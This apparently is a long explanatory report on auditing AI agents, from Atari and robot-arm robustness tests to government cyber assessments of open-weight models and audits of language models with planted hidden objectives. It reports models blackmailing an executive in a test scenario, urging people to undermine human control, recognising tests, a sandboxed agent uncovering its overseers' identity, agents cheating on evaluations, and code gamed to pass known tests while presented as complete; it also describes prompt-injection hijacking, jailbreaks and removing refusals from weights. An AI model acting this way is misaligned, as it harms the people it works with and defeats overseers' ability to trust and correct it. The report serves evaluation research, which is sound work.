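An altered version of Pong tests whether an agent relies on its opponent's paddle. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball's height, so an agent can use that paddle to estimate where the ball is. In the altered game, the opponent's paddle stays still while the ball travels toward the agent, and the ball remains visible. Agents that rely on the paddle do worse. Maps of the pixels that most influence the agent highlight the ball and both paddles, so someone who saw only the maps might conclude that the agent was tracking the ball.

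The researchers recruited about 130 people to check that the variations were easier, with at least eight people for each of 15 games. Each person practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and one variation for 15 minutes each. Average scores were higher on the variation in 13 games, slightly lower in Bank Heist and clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where the change was a new maze. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard deep-learning agents, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games.

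That comparison overstates how fragile the agents are in general. Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them, so 10 of 15 isn't the failure rate for simplified games in general. People also played the variation last, after more practice. On a wider set of about 30 variations of 17 games, every kind of agent did significantly worse, but IMPALA's average score stayed above that of expert humans.

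The researchers conclude that the agents "consistently" learned shortcuts. The evidence from Pong is convincing, because the change removed one known cue and left the rest of the game playable. The evidence from Freeway is weaker, because an agent trained with moving traffic has never seen a road full of parked cars, and its lower score doesn't show which feature of the traffic it had relied on.

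Changes of colour barely affected agents that received a list of objects instead of raw pixels. Most changes to the gameplay still hurt their performance, so recognising what was on the screen was not their only problem.

### Robot arms in rearranged scenes

Robots have no official rule book, so auditors use simulators that may differ from the place where a robot will work. LIBERO is a popular set of simulated tasks for robot arms, such as putting a bottle in a basket. The policies tested on it are *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Many succeed more than 90% of the time, but the test scenes are nearly identical to the training scenes.

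Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, made seven kinds of change to these scenes and tested ten public checkpoints. Nine of the ten had learned to act by imitating recorded demonstrations. The tenth, RIPT-VLA, is a version of one of them, OpenVLA-OFT, with reinforcement learning added afterward. The table gives the fall in success rate in percentage points, with averages calculated from the results for the individual checkpoints:

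| What changed | Average of ten | OpenVLA-OFT | RIPT-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 62.1 | 37.4 | 39.2 |
| Arm's starting position | 60.1 | 59.9 | 60.8 |
| Image noise | 39.8 | 20.4 | 23.7 |
| Object layout | 29.7 | 20.0 | 21.0 |
| Lighting | 29.6 | 11.3 | 9.6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 25.3 | 15.6 | 17.4 |
| Background | 23.1 | 4.7 | 7.1 |

The last two columns are very similar. OpenVLA-OFT apparently had these weaknesses before the reinforcement learning, which neither removed them nor made them much worse. This comparison covers only one pair of models, and robots trained by reinforcement learning from scratch could behave differently.

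OpenVLA-OFT uses one camera on the robot's wrist and another that views the scene from outside. When the outside camera was moved, a version with only that camera lost 78.5 points, about twice as much as the version with both.

Fei and colleagues found that the models often ignore their instructions, which makes the modest loss from rewording them less reassuring. When they gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success rate hardly changed on one group of tasks and fell substantially only on the group with the longest tasks. When they changed the object named in the instruction, such as from the alphabet soup to the tomato sauce, success dropped almost to zero, and the arm usually went for the original object.

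*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows the same problem in individual runs. A robot arm told to pick up salad dressing made nearly the same movements when the instruction was "fdsgfdsgsd". It grabbed a can of soup that stood in the dressing's usual place, and when that place was empty, it closed its gripper anyway.

In another test, researchers moved the target object by different amounts. Two models, OpenVLA and π0, failed once the object was more than 0.2 units from its usual position in the simulator. A newer one, π0.5, still succeeded some of the time up to about 0.4 units. All three learned by imitation, so this brittleness is not limited to reinforcement learning.

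Newer robot policies handle changes better. One in *RoboSeed* (2026) succeeds in 96.75% of ordinary LIBERO runs and 80.03% of the 10,030 altered ones, without extra training on the alterations. The method in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reaches 98.3% under changed lighting, but only 69.7% when the camera has been moved and 66.0% when the arm starts in a different position. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) reports a method that makes a policy much less sensitive to visual changes, but problems with instructions and starting positions remain.

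### Measuring sensitivity

A simple measure of sensitivity is the performance an agent loses under one stated change *d*. If *S*₀ is its success rate in the original setting and *S*_d its rate after the change, then

loss = *S*₀ − *S*_d

relative loss = (*S*₀ − *S*_d)/*S*₀

It helps to report both absolute and relative losses. When the camera moved, π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 15.8%, and that of another model, WorldVLA, fell from 79.1% to 0.3%. The absolute losses are almost equal, at 78.4 and 78.8 points, but the relative losses are 83% and more than 99%, because π0 still succeeds occasionally and WorldVLA almost never does. For game scores, the auditor should first subtract the score from random play in each version, as Blüml and colleagues do, since an agent can score points in an easier game without doing anything useful.

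For a fair comparison, *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a newer robot benchmark, compares each policy's performance with its own performance in the unaltered setting, using the same harness. The number of runs also matters. If an agent's true success rate is 80% in both settings and the auditor runs it 50 times in each, chance alone can produce a gap of 15 points.

Auditors should also state the size of the change. Another auditor can repeat a test in which the object moved 0.2 units, and testing a series of distances shows where the agent begins to fail. LIBERO-Plus sorts its altered tasks into five difficulty levels, but *See What Matters* (2026) explains that the level depends on how many of four existing models could do the task. A level-3 change is therefore moderately difficult for those four models, but may be easy or hard for another.

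A large drop in performance shows that the agent depends on whatever the auditor changed. If the change removes one cue and leaves the task at least as easy, as in Pong, the drop is good evidence that the agent relies on that cue. The drop doesn't show why the agent has this dependence. For example, a robot that fails when its camera moves may have trained with a fixed camera, or may lack a second camera to fall back on. Auditors would need to train or compare other models to distinguish these explanations.

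The auditor also can't tell from the loss how often the robot will fail at work. If someone knocks the camera out of place in one run in a hundred, a loss of 37.4 points lowers overall success by about 0.4 points. If the buyer mounts the camera differently from the start, success falls by the full 37.4 points. To choose between these figures, the auditor would need to know about the buyer's workplace, and would also need to find out whether the simulated change matches the real one.

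A small loss also needs checking, because an agent that ignores its instructions will behave the same when they are reworded. The auditor should also make a change that the agent should respond to, such as naming a different object.

### Changes chosen in advance and changes found by search

The changes to the Atari games and robot scenes came from lists people wrote beforehand, while KataGo's attacker had to find its own. Lists let auditors compare agents on equal terms and give a failure rate for a stated set of situations, but they cover only problems someone has imagined. Wang and colleagues tried several hand-written strategies against the patched KataGo and none worked well, so an auditor who tried only those would have missed the ring.

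People can also write down general rules that an agent should obey. In *Beyond Value*, Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022) asked AI researchers to write such rules for an agent that plays a two-lane strategy game by predicting what will happen next. One rule was that swapping the top and bottom lanes should swap the agent's predictions, and another was that a damaged base never regains health. The participants found previously unknown flaws. This method needs no reward function, but it works only if people can read the agent's predictions.

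Deliberately searching for harmful changes usually does more damage than making random changes of the same size. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary learned which moves to take away from a player of Leduc, a small poker game, in about 65 game states. The player's average score fell to −2.32, compared with −1.03 when a program took moves away in the same number of randomly chosen states. An auditor who tested only random removals would have greatly underestimated the damage an intelligent opponent could do, though the adversary's result would be a poor forecast of the damage from accidental faults.

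A search can look for varied behaviour instead of the worst case. In *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2025) evolve a set of starting positions, keeping those that lead to runs unlike the ones already found. They compare runs by the agent's route, how much ground it covers and how certain it is of its actions. This can uncover odd behaviour even if the auditor doesn't know the reward, but a person still has to decide which odd runs are dangerous.

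Auditors can combine the two approaches by first searching for a failure, then defining the family of situations it belongs to and measuring how often the agent fails across them. For KataGo, the family would be positions with rings of different sizes, in different places and with different stones inside. The family has to be broad because Tseng and colleagues' attackers kept winning with new kinds of ring that were no harder for a human to handle. Networks that the next attacker could beat would have passed a test built only from the first attacker's games.

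## Tests of the open-weight agents GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

A language-model agent will attempt almost anything a user describes, unlike a Go program or a robot arm, which has one job and therefore a clear standard of failure. An auditor of such an agent has to choose the tasks as well as supply the harness. In the summer of 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the United States, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for two of the strongest open-weight models.

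Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, and NIST (2026) published it on 17 July. CAISI ran its own tests using the public weights and the instructions Z.ai published with them.

### Getting GLM-5.2 to run properly

CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. A company that hosts a model can filter requests or change settings without telling its customers. CAISI warns that tests of a hosted copy might give different results, especially on security and refusals.

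Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 in a full-precision version, which stores each weight in 16 bits, and an FP8 version, which uses 8. FP8 halves the memory needed but rounds the weights more coarsely. CAISI chose the FP8 version because a listing on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to model hosts, suggested that Z.ai was serving that version to its own users. CAISI also followed Z.ai's recommendations on the system prompt, the randomness of the output, the length of the reasoning and whether to keep earlier reasoning in the conversation.

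To check for mistakes, CAISI then repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and AIME 2026 (a mathematics competition). It reproduced both scores. If CAISI had loaded the weights incorrectly, or if the rounding had done serious damage, its scores should have been lower than Z.ai's.

This check is sensible, but it tests little of how a model behaves as an agent. Both tests consist of self-contained questions, so neither requires a long series of tool calls. Kimi K2's faulty template, which broke tool calls over several turns, might have passed a check like this. Z.ai had published no scores for hacking, hijacking or refusals, the areas that mattered most for safety, so CAISI had nothing to reproduce there.

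The wording of the prompt also affected the results. On three other mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, a short final answer and a confidence level. Without it, scores were 5–10% lower. CAISI doesn't explain the drop. The model may have reasoned less well, or the grading program may have had trouble finding its answers.

### What a score of 21.4% means

ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each one, the agent receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has 300 messages to build the most powerful attack it can. The test checks for 16 achievements. The easier ones include reaching the faulty code and reproducing a crash. The most serious is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the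 target.

A model's score is the percentage of available achievements it reaches across all tasks. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, which would be about 140 of 656 achievements if all 16 were available in every task. A model could reach that many by crashing V8 in most tasks without ever taking control of it, so the score is not the percentage of vulnerabilities that GLM-5.2 could fully exploit.

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and three closed US models show how the gap varied from test to test:

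| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

PortBench is CAISI's own private test. Private tests partly make up for the secrecy of training data, because a model can't have memorised unpublished answers. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on PortBench CAISI found it significantly below even the older Opus 4.6. Leaked answers to public tests could explain some of this difference, as could the type of task, since a model may be good at fixing bugs but bad at translating whole programs.

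The harness and the budget affected these scores too. CAISI mostly used a simple harness in which the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. Its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', and it thinks differences in instructions, harness and budget are the likely reason. The budget for hacking puzzles was a million weighted tokens per attempt:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

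For example, an agent might write 300,000 tokens and read a million different ones, with 20 million input tokens in total because the harness keeps resending the conversation. It would use 300,000 + 230,000 + 400,000 = 930,000 and have to stop soon afterward, even if it was close to an answer. In a separate study, AISI found that raising such caps changes the capability a test measures.

To compare models across tests, CAISI estimated an ability *θ* for each model and a difficulty *δ* for each task, so that

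chance of success = 1/(1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*)))

It then rescaled the results so that each 400-point increase means ten times the odds of success. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher should solve it about 91% of the time. On this scale, GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reached a similar result with different tests. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6. On longer simulated attacks, it matched only Opus 4.5, which is three months older than Opus 4.6. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck in the longer attacks because it lacked hacking skill or because it was bad at carrying out long plans.

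### Trying to hijack the agent

An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in a user's email that the agent then reads and follows. CAISI measures this with HijackEval, a private test in which the agent works in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI hides an attack in one of these and records whether the agent carries out all or part of the attacker's task.

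The main test covers all twelve combinations of four attacker tasks and three hiding places. For each combination, CAISI tries 31 publicly available attacks on a set of practice scenarios, picks the one that works best against the model being tested, and then uses it on separate test scenarios. This imitates an attacker who has practised on a copy of the model. Measuring success on separate scenarios keeps lucky results in practice from inflating the measured success rate.

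None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI doesn't give the number of test scenarios, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on the true hijacking rate. The zero-failures formula would put that bound at 22% for twelve scenarios, one per combination, and at 1% for 300 independent scenarios.

CAISI also ran an automated search for new attacks tailored to each model, but only for one attacker task and one place to hide the attack. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models in the comparison but fewer than the closed US models. KataGo's defences had the same weakness, as they stopped old attackers and then lost to new ones. The perfect score against public attacks therefore covers only 31 known attacks, and is little evidence of safety against an attacker who is willing to search for new ones.

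An attacker who has the weights of GLM-5.2 can use gradients to improve an attack and can practise as often as they like without anyone noticing. CAISI's search probably didn't use gradients, because CAISI ran the same kind of search against closed models, whose gradients it presumably couldn't compute.

### Refusals and the lower bound

CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to stop a model from refusing. But when CAISI gave it 10 ExploitBench tasks, it worked on all of them without refusing.

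The likely reason is that the ExploitBench tasks call for an attack without stating a bad purpose. Security staff also build such attacks to test their own systems, so a model that refused every such request would be much less useful to them. But a model that refuses only when the user admits to bad intentions will stop few competent attackers. The ten tasks establish that GLM-5.2 will help build exploits, but with so few tasks, its true refusal rate could still be as high as 26%.

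GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than US ones. Jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI graded whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave but didn't check accuracy, so these results don't show whether the answers would have helped anyone.

CAISI describes its misuse results as a lower bound because they measure only what people can get from GLM-5.2 by prompting it. Anyone who runs the weights can also remove the refusals, and CAISI didn't test any version altered this way. One method, *abliteration*, is to look for a direction in the network's activations that separates refusing from complying, then edit the weights so that the network can no longer use it. AISI notes that people with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily.

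The developers of the US models run separate filters around them, which CAISI turned off to measure capability and on to measure refusals. It tested GLM-5.2 without added filters both times, since a person who hosts the model at home wouldn't have any. This is the right way to compare what the public can get from each model, but a poor measure of how well each developer trained the model itself to refuse.

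### How capable GLM-5.2 could become

Removing GLM-5.2's refusals would probably have changed its ExploitBench score very little. The model hadn't refused the tasks that CAISI checked, so its score was limited mostly by a lack of skill. Biology may be different, because the model refused some biology requests and these tests didn't measure how much correct and dangerous knowledge it withheld by refusing.

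Skill can also increase after release. AISI says its set-up "likely slightly underestimates" what open-weight models can do, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. "Slightly" may be right for the gains from better prompts and a better harness, but further training can add far more. According to *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.2's successor, the new model has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its gains come from further training. It more than doubles GLM-5.2's scores on tests of exploitation, and Z.ai says that hacking ability grew faster than the company had expected.

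Outside tests support the developer's account. Japan's AI Safety Institute found in an October evaluation that GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code was more than twice its predecessor's, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks. It completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions.

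A July test of GLM-5.2 couldn't have shown the limit of what its base model could learn to do by August. Most people who download a model can't train it as Z.ai did, because they lack the training tasks, expertise and computing power. A well-funded group might have some of each. An auditor making a worst-case claim therefore has to say what resources the claim assumes a user has, and to try fine-tuning as well as prompting.

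CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In their own simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time and never got past those of Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai. They also compared Claude with its safeguards in place to a model whose users can remove any safeguard, so the difference in results partly reflects the decision to release the weights.

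Capability scores can be too high as well as too low. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that gets a point by exploiting a flaw in the test hasn't shown the skill the test was meant to measure. Auditors can often catch this by reading the agent's transcripts, which is a good reason to keep them.

### Kimi K3 before its weights were public

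Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The joint UK AISI / CAISI (2026) assessment came out on 23 July, so the two institutes tested the model before the public could download it. They say the "hosting setup" restricted them to a selection of cyber tests, but they don't say who hosted the model or whether they had more than black-box access. They may well have had less access than anyone with enough hardware would have a few days later.

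Testing early still helps, because a warning is most useful before the weights are public. After that, the developer can't withdraw them.

On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives an average of 76.2% for the top US models. Kimi K3 didn't achieve arbitrary code execution in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models achieved it in 20 on average. Kimi K3's score must therefore have come entirely from less serious achievements.

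CAISI had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on the same test two weeks earlier, and neither assessment explains the difference. CAISI put the uncertainty of its own score at 0.9 points. If that is a standard error and the newer score has a similar one, the difference is about twice what chance would typically produce. A change in set-up may have contributed. The difference is small next to the gap between GLM-5.2 and the US models but about a third of the gap between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so open-weight models with similar scores need to be compared using a common set-up.

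The institutes also ran Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 computers and a planned route of 32 steps through it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the route. The trade publication TechInformed lists the stages:

1. exploring the network and breaking into a website;
2. stealing passwords and moving to other computers;
3. analysing compiled software and attacking a system that issues commands to other machines;
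4. corrupting the pipeline that builds the company's software;
5. stealing the data.

The best US models completed an average of 28.5 steps, Kimi K3 completed 17 and GLM-5.2 completed 11. The later steps take longer and need more specialised knowledge, so a model that reaches step 17 has done less than half the work.

Kimi K3 completed the whole route in one of its ten attempts. Without that run, its average would have been about step 15. The two best closed models had completed it in six and seven attempts out of ten. With so few attempts, the rates are imprecise, and Kimi K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

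The institutes conclude from the one completed attempt that Kimi K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" without human help once someone has given it initial access and told it to attack. They also note that the simulation has no defenders or defensive software, that the agent is not penalized for setting off alarms, and that the designers deliberately built in a route that works.

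These conditions matter a lot for an agent that usually fails. If each attempt succeeds independently one time in ten, an attacker needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success. A failed attempt in the simulation uses only computing time, but an early failure in a real company might alert the security staff, who could then close the route before the next attempt.

The institutes give a wider margin of error for Kimi K3's overall hacking ability than for that of other models, because they estimated it from ExploitBench alone. They also report that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this work. The assessment doesn't cover hijacking, and neither does CAISI's evaluation of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which covered capability, political censorship and downloads.

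AISI had said it would test Kimi K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 once the weights were public, but its publication list included no such test in late November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October after removing hacking material from its training data. Neither institute had listed an evaluation of that model, and the newest model on the NIST list in early December was GLM-5.3. Results for Kimi K3 don't carry over to Kimi K3.1 Pro, because the change was meant to alter the ability the institutes had measured.

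### One model in two set-ups

Hacking tests measure what a model can do when a user asks, not whether it would do harm on its own initiative. Agarwal (2026) examined the latter for Anzen Research in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, using scenarios published by researchers at Anthropic. The best known scenario tests whether the model resorts to blackmail. The model works as a company's email assistant and discovers that an executive is about to replace it and is having an affair.

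Agarwal ran Kimi K3 in two configurations, with 100 runs of each scenario in each:

| | First configuration | Second configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Moonshot, through OpenRouter | Together, a cloud company, using the official weights |
| Reasoning before answering | On | Off |
| Host's content filter | On | Off |
| Runs with blackmail | 4% | 22% or 26% |

Two automatic grading methods produced the two figures for the second configuration. In two other scenarios, where the model could leak secrets or let someone die, Kimi K3 did neither. For comparison, the blackmail rate was 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13% for GPT-4o and 98% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

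The difference between 4% and 22% is too large to be chance. Agarwal concludes that the filter and the reasoning mode each change the results several-fold, but this experiment can't show that, because the host, the filter and the reasoning mode all changed at once. Any one of them could account for the whole gap, or two could have opposite effects that partly cancel. To separate them, an auditor would have to change one at a time, which is easy with the weights on a private server. The auditor could run the scenario with reasoning on and off, then repeat both runs with a filter added, keeping the server and all other settings fixed.

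Agarwal also calls the first configuration a lower bound on misbehaviour. This is plausible for the filter, since blocking some answers can only hide bad ones, but it doesn't follow for reasoning. Reasoning first might make a model less likely to choose blackmail, or more likely if the reasoning shows that blackmail would succeed.

The filter had a much clearer effect on the results for harmless requests. In the first configuration, Kimi K3 appeared to refuse 70% of them, but most of these were empty replies from Moonshot's filter. When Agarwal ran the weights without the filter, the rate was 4%. An auditor who had used only Moonshot's service would have concluded that the model was badly overcautious.

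Other results changed just as much. Kimi K3's score on a test of honesty under pressure fell from 0.94 in the first configuration to 0.508 in the second, and the share of runs in which it tried to persuade people to undermine human control rose from 7% to 95%.

All of these tests were single-turn and gave the model no tools. In the blackmail scenario, Kimi K3 wrote one reply. It never sent an email, saw a response or had a chance to change course. The results are much weaker evidence of what Kimi K3 would do as an agent than of what it writes when it reads a story about one.

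The audit has its own weaknesses. It has one author, and Moonshot had not yet replied to it. It describes all of its logs as public, but elsewhere says that the detailed logs of Kimi K3's answers to two knowledge tests are missing from the public collection. Its graders were also closed models, and a company can revoke access to those, unlike a checkpoint that an auditor has already downloaded. OpenAI revoked Agarwal's access after the audit sent it large numbers of questions about dangerous biology.

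### When the model recognises the test

Kimi K3 often wrote that it was being tested. Agarwal counted only explicit statements that the scenario was a test of the model itself. Agarwal read 100 transcripts and found such a statement in every one. Two language models used as graders found one in 93% and 73% of the transcripts. They missed the rest mainly because they were given only the first 6,000 characters of each transcript. Since every transcript contained such a statement, this check can't measure how often the graders report one that isn't there.

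Kimi K3 used the phrase "agentic misalignment", the name of the published test, in 42 of the 100 transcripts and mentioned Anthropic in 53. Its training data probably included text about the test, but outsiders can't confirm this without access to that data.

In the second configuration, Kimi K3's output described the scenario as a test in 91% of blackmail runs, 36% of leaking runs and 98% of runs in which someone could die. Among the other models, this happened in 61% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1% with DeepSeek V4 Pro and none with GPT-4o.

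This makes the blackmail rate hard to interpret. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, or it may treat the scenario as fiction and play the villain. If 91 of 100 runs contained a statement about testing and at least 22 contained blackmail, then at least 13 contained both. Recognising the test didn't prevent blackmail in those runs, but the transcripts can't show whether Kimi K3 would have blackmailed a real executive. The 0% rate in the scenario where someone could die isn't very reassuring either, because the model nearly always said that it was a test.

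Better-written scenarios, particularly unpublished ones, would help hide the test from the agent. This is harder when the agent has tools, because it can use them to inspect its surroundings. In April 2026, AISI described putting an open-source agent in a closed-off computer on its research platform. Despite precautions, the agent worked out AISI's name, the identity of a person running it, and a timeline of some of AISI's research.

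### Steering a model away from the idea of a test

An auditor with the weights can instead keep the scenario unchanged and use activation steering, the method that made the maze agent ignore its cheese. The steering vector is the model's activations on text that implies real use minus its activations on text that implies a test. Adding this vector to the model's activations during a test should make the model more likely to treat the situation as real.

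Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, tried this on a model they had deliberately trained to behave differently in tests. They first trained it on documents describing a model that writes type hints (optional labels in Python code) only when it is being evaluated. The documents also described a cue that always means a test. They then trained the model further, rewarding type hints in test settings. The finished model used type hints more often in tests than in ordinary use.

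Steering made the model act as it did in ordinary use, even when the cue was present. The researchers had built the steering vector from the original model, before any of the special training. An auditor therefore doesn't have to build the vector from the model under suspicion, and can use a base model or an earlier checkpoint if the developer has published one.

The experiment was easier than a real audit because Hua and colleagues had trained their model to behave a certain way when it didn't think it was being tested, so they could see that the steering had worked. Nobody knows how Kimi K3 behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested, so its steering can't be checked in the same way. Type hints are also a harmless habit that a program can count, and a vector that suppresses them may have less effect on a model's judgement about blackmail.

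An auditor could still learn something by running the blackmail scenario without steering, with the steering vector, and with a random vector of the same size. If blackmail became more common only with the steering vector, that would be good evidence that the model holds back partly because it recognises the test. If the rate stayed the same, the auditor would need to find out whether the steering had worked at all. The auditor could count how often the model still mentions a test, but this is a weak check because the vector might stop the model from writing about tests without changing whether it recognises them.

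Steering also requires control of the computer that runs the network, and ordinary hosting services don't let customers edit activations. The version of Kimi K3 that Agarwal tested stores most of its 2.8 trillion weights at about 4 bits each, so the weights alone take up about 1.4 terabytes of memory. Everyone has white-box access to Kimi K3 in principle, but few independent auditors can afford the hardware to use it.

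## Language models with planted objectives or concealed abilities

Nobody has a complete list of Kimi K3's flaws, so nobody can say how many its auditors missed. To measure an audit's *miss rate*, the share of flawed models that auditors fail to catch, researchers need models with known flaws. So they train a flaw into a language model and ask auditors who don't know what it is to find it. TrojAI did the same with triggers in small agents. In a language model, the planted flaw can be an objective that shapes many different answers, or an ability that the model doesn't show in tests.

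A good test also includes sound models. An auditor who accuses every model has a miss rate of zero, so a miss rate means little without the *false-alarm rate*, the share of sound models the auditor accuses.

### A hidden objective and four teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted an objective in a language model, trained it to conceal that objective, and had four teams investigate the model. The objective was to get high scores by exploiting biases in *reward models*, programs that score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. A reward model can be biased toward features of an answer that people don't care about.

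*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) notes that three of the four teams found the objective. Those three could study the weights and search the training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages. One successful method, according to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into patterns called features, each of which ideally matches one concept. The teams inferred the objective from which features were active.

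The game shows that weights and training data together can be enough to find a planted objective. It can't show how much each contributed, because the successful teams had both and the other team had neither. Skill or luck could also explain part of the result, since only one team worked without them.

A later experiment comes closer to testing the weights alone. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, worked on an open copy of the model that other researchers had built from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a public model. Their method has three steps:

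1. Train many copies of the public model, each with a different known behaviour.
2. Train one *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, so that any of these copies describes its own behaviour when the adapter is attached.
3. Attach the adapter to the suspect model and ask it general questions about how it behaves.

The suspect model's answers to 100 questions disclosed 2 of its 52 planted biases without the adapter and 16 with it. No answer disclosed the objective behind all of them, which was to please reward models. An auditor would have had a list of odd habits to check but no explanation for them, whereas Marks and colleagues' successful teams could look for an explanation in the training data.

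Shenoy and colleagues made the adapter without the suspect model's training data, but they used nearly 600 specially trained models, all of which had to start from the same public model as the suspect.

### AuditBench and its AI investigator

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterward they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues instead used an AI investigator that starts each audit with no memory of earlier ones. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. For example, one model flatters every user, and another gives nothing but praise to people who work at Anthropic. A third responds to impossible programming problems with code that passes only the known tests, and presents it as a full solution.

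The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on invented documents that describe it. They also used two methods to stop the models from admitting the behaviour. The milder method trained the model on evasive answers, and the stronger one also penalised the admissions the model used to make. Each combination of behaviour, planting method and concealment method produced one model, for a total of 56 (14 × 2 × 2).

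The investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the audited model and usually had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if a grading model judged any of them correct. Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 set-ups and ran 16 audits per model with each.

Three of the tools change how the investigator prompts the model under investigation. *Text completion* gives the model raw text to continue, without the markers that normally separate the user from the assistant. *User sampling* has it write the user's next message instead of its own reply. *Prefilling* sets the first words of its answer. In the assisted version of each tool, a helper model writes many varied prompts and returns all the results at once.

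| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, assisted | 58.0% |
| User sampling, assisted | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, assisted | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three, unassisted | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of ready-made test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

User sampling worked well on the model that praises Anthropic's staff. When the model had to write users' messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how it treated people from different companies. With the assisted tool, the investigator reached the right answer in 15 of 16 audits of one version of this model and 14 of 16 of another. None of the tools that read or changed activations helped.

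Open weights can help auditors even if they don't examine the network's internals. The best tools work without the internals but require control over the exact text that the model receives. Anyone who runs the weights has that control, while a hosted chat service may not offer it.

How the researchers planted the flaw mattered as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of audits of models that were trained on documents and taught not to admit the flaw by the milder of two methods. For models trained on conversations with the stronger method, the average was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The five tools that use a model's internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group that was easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3 to 4 points on models trained with the stronger method.

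A low score can also result from a badly made tool. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested a new version of honesty steering on the models trained on documents. The investigator found the behaviour in 83% to 91% of audits with the new version, compared with 35% to 39% with the original.

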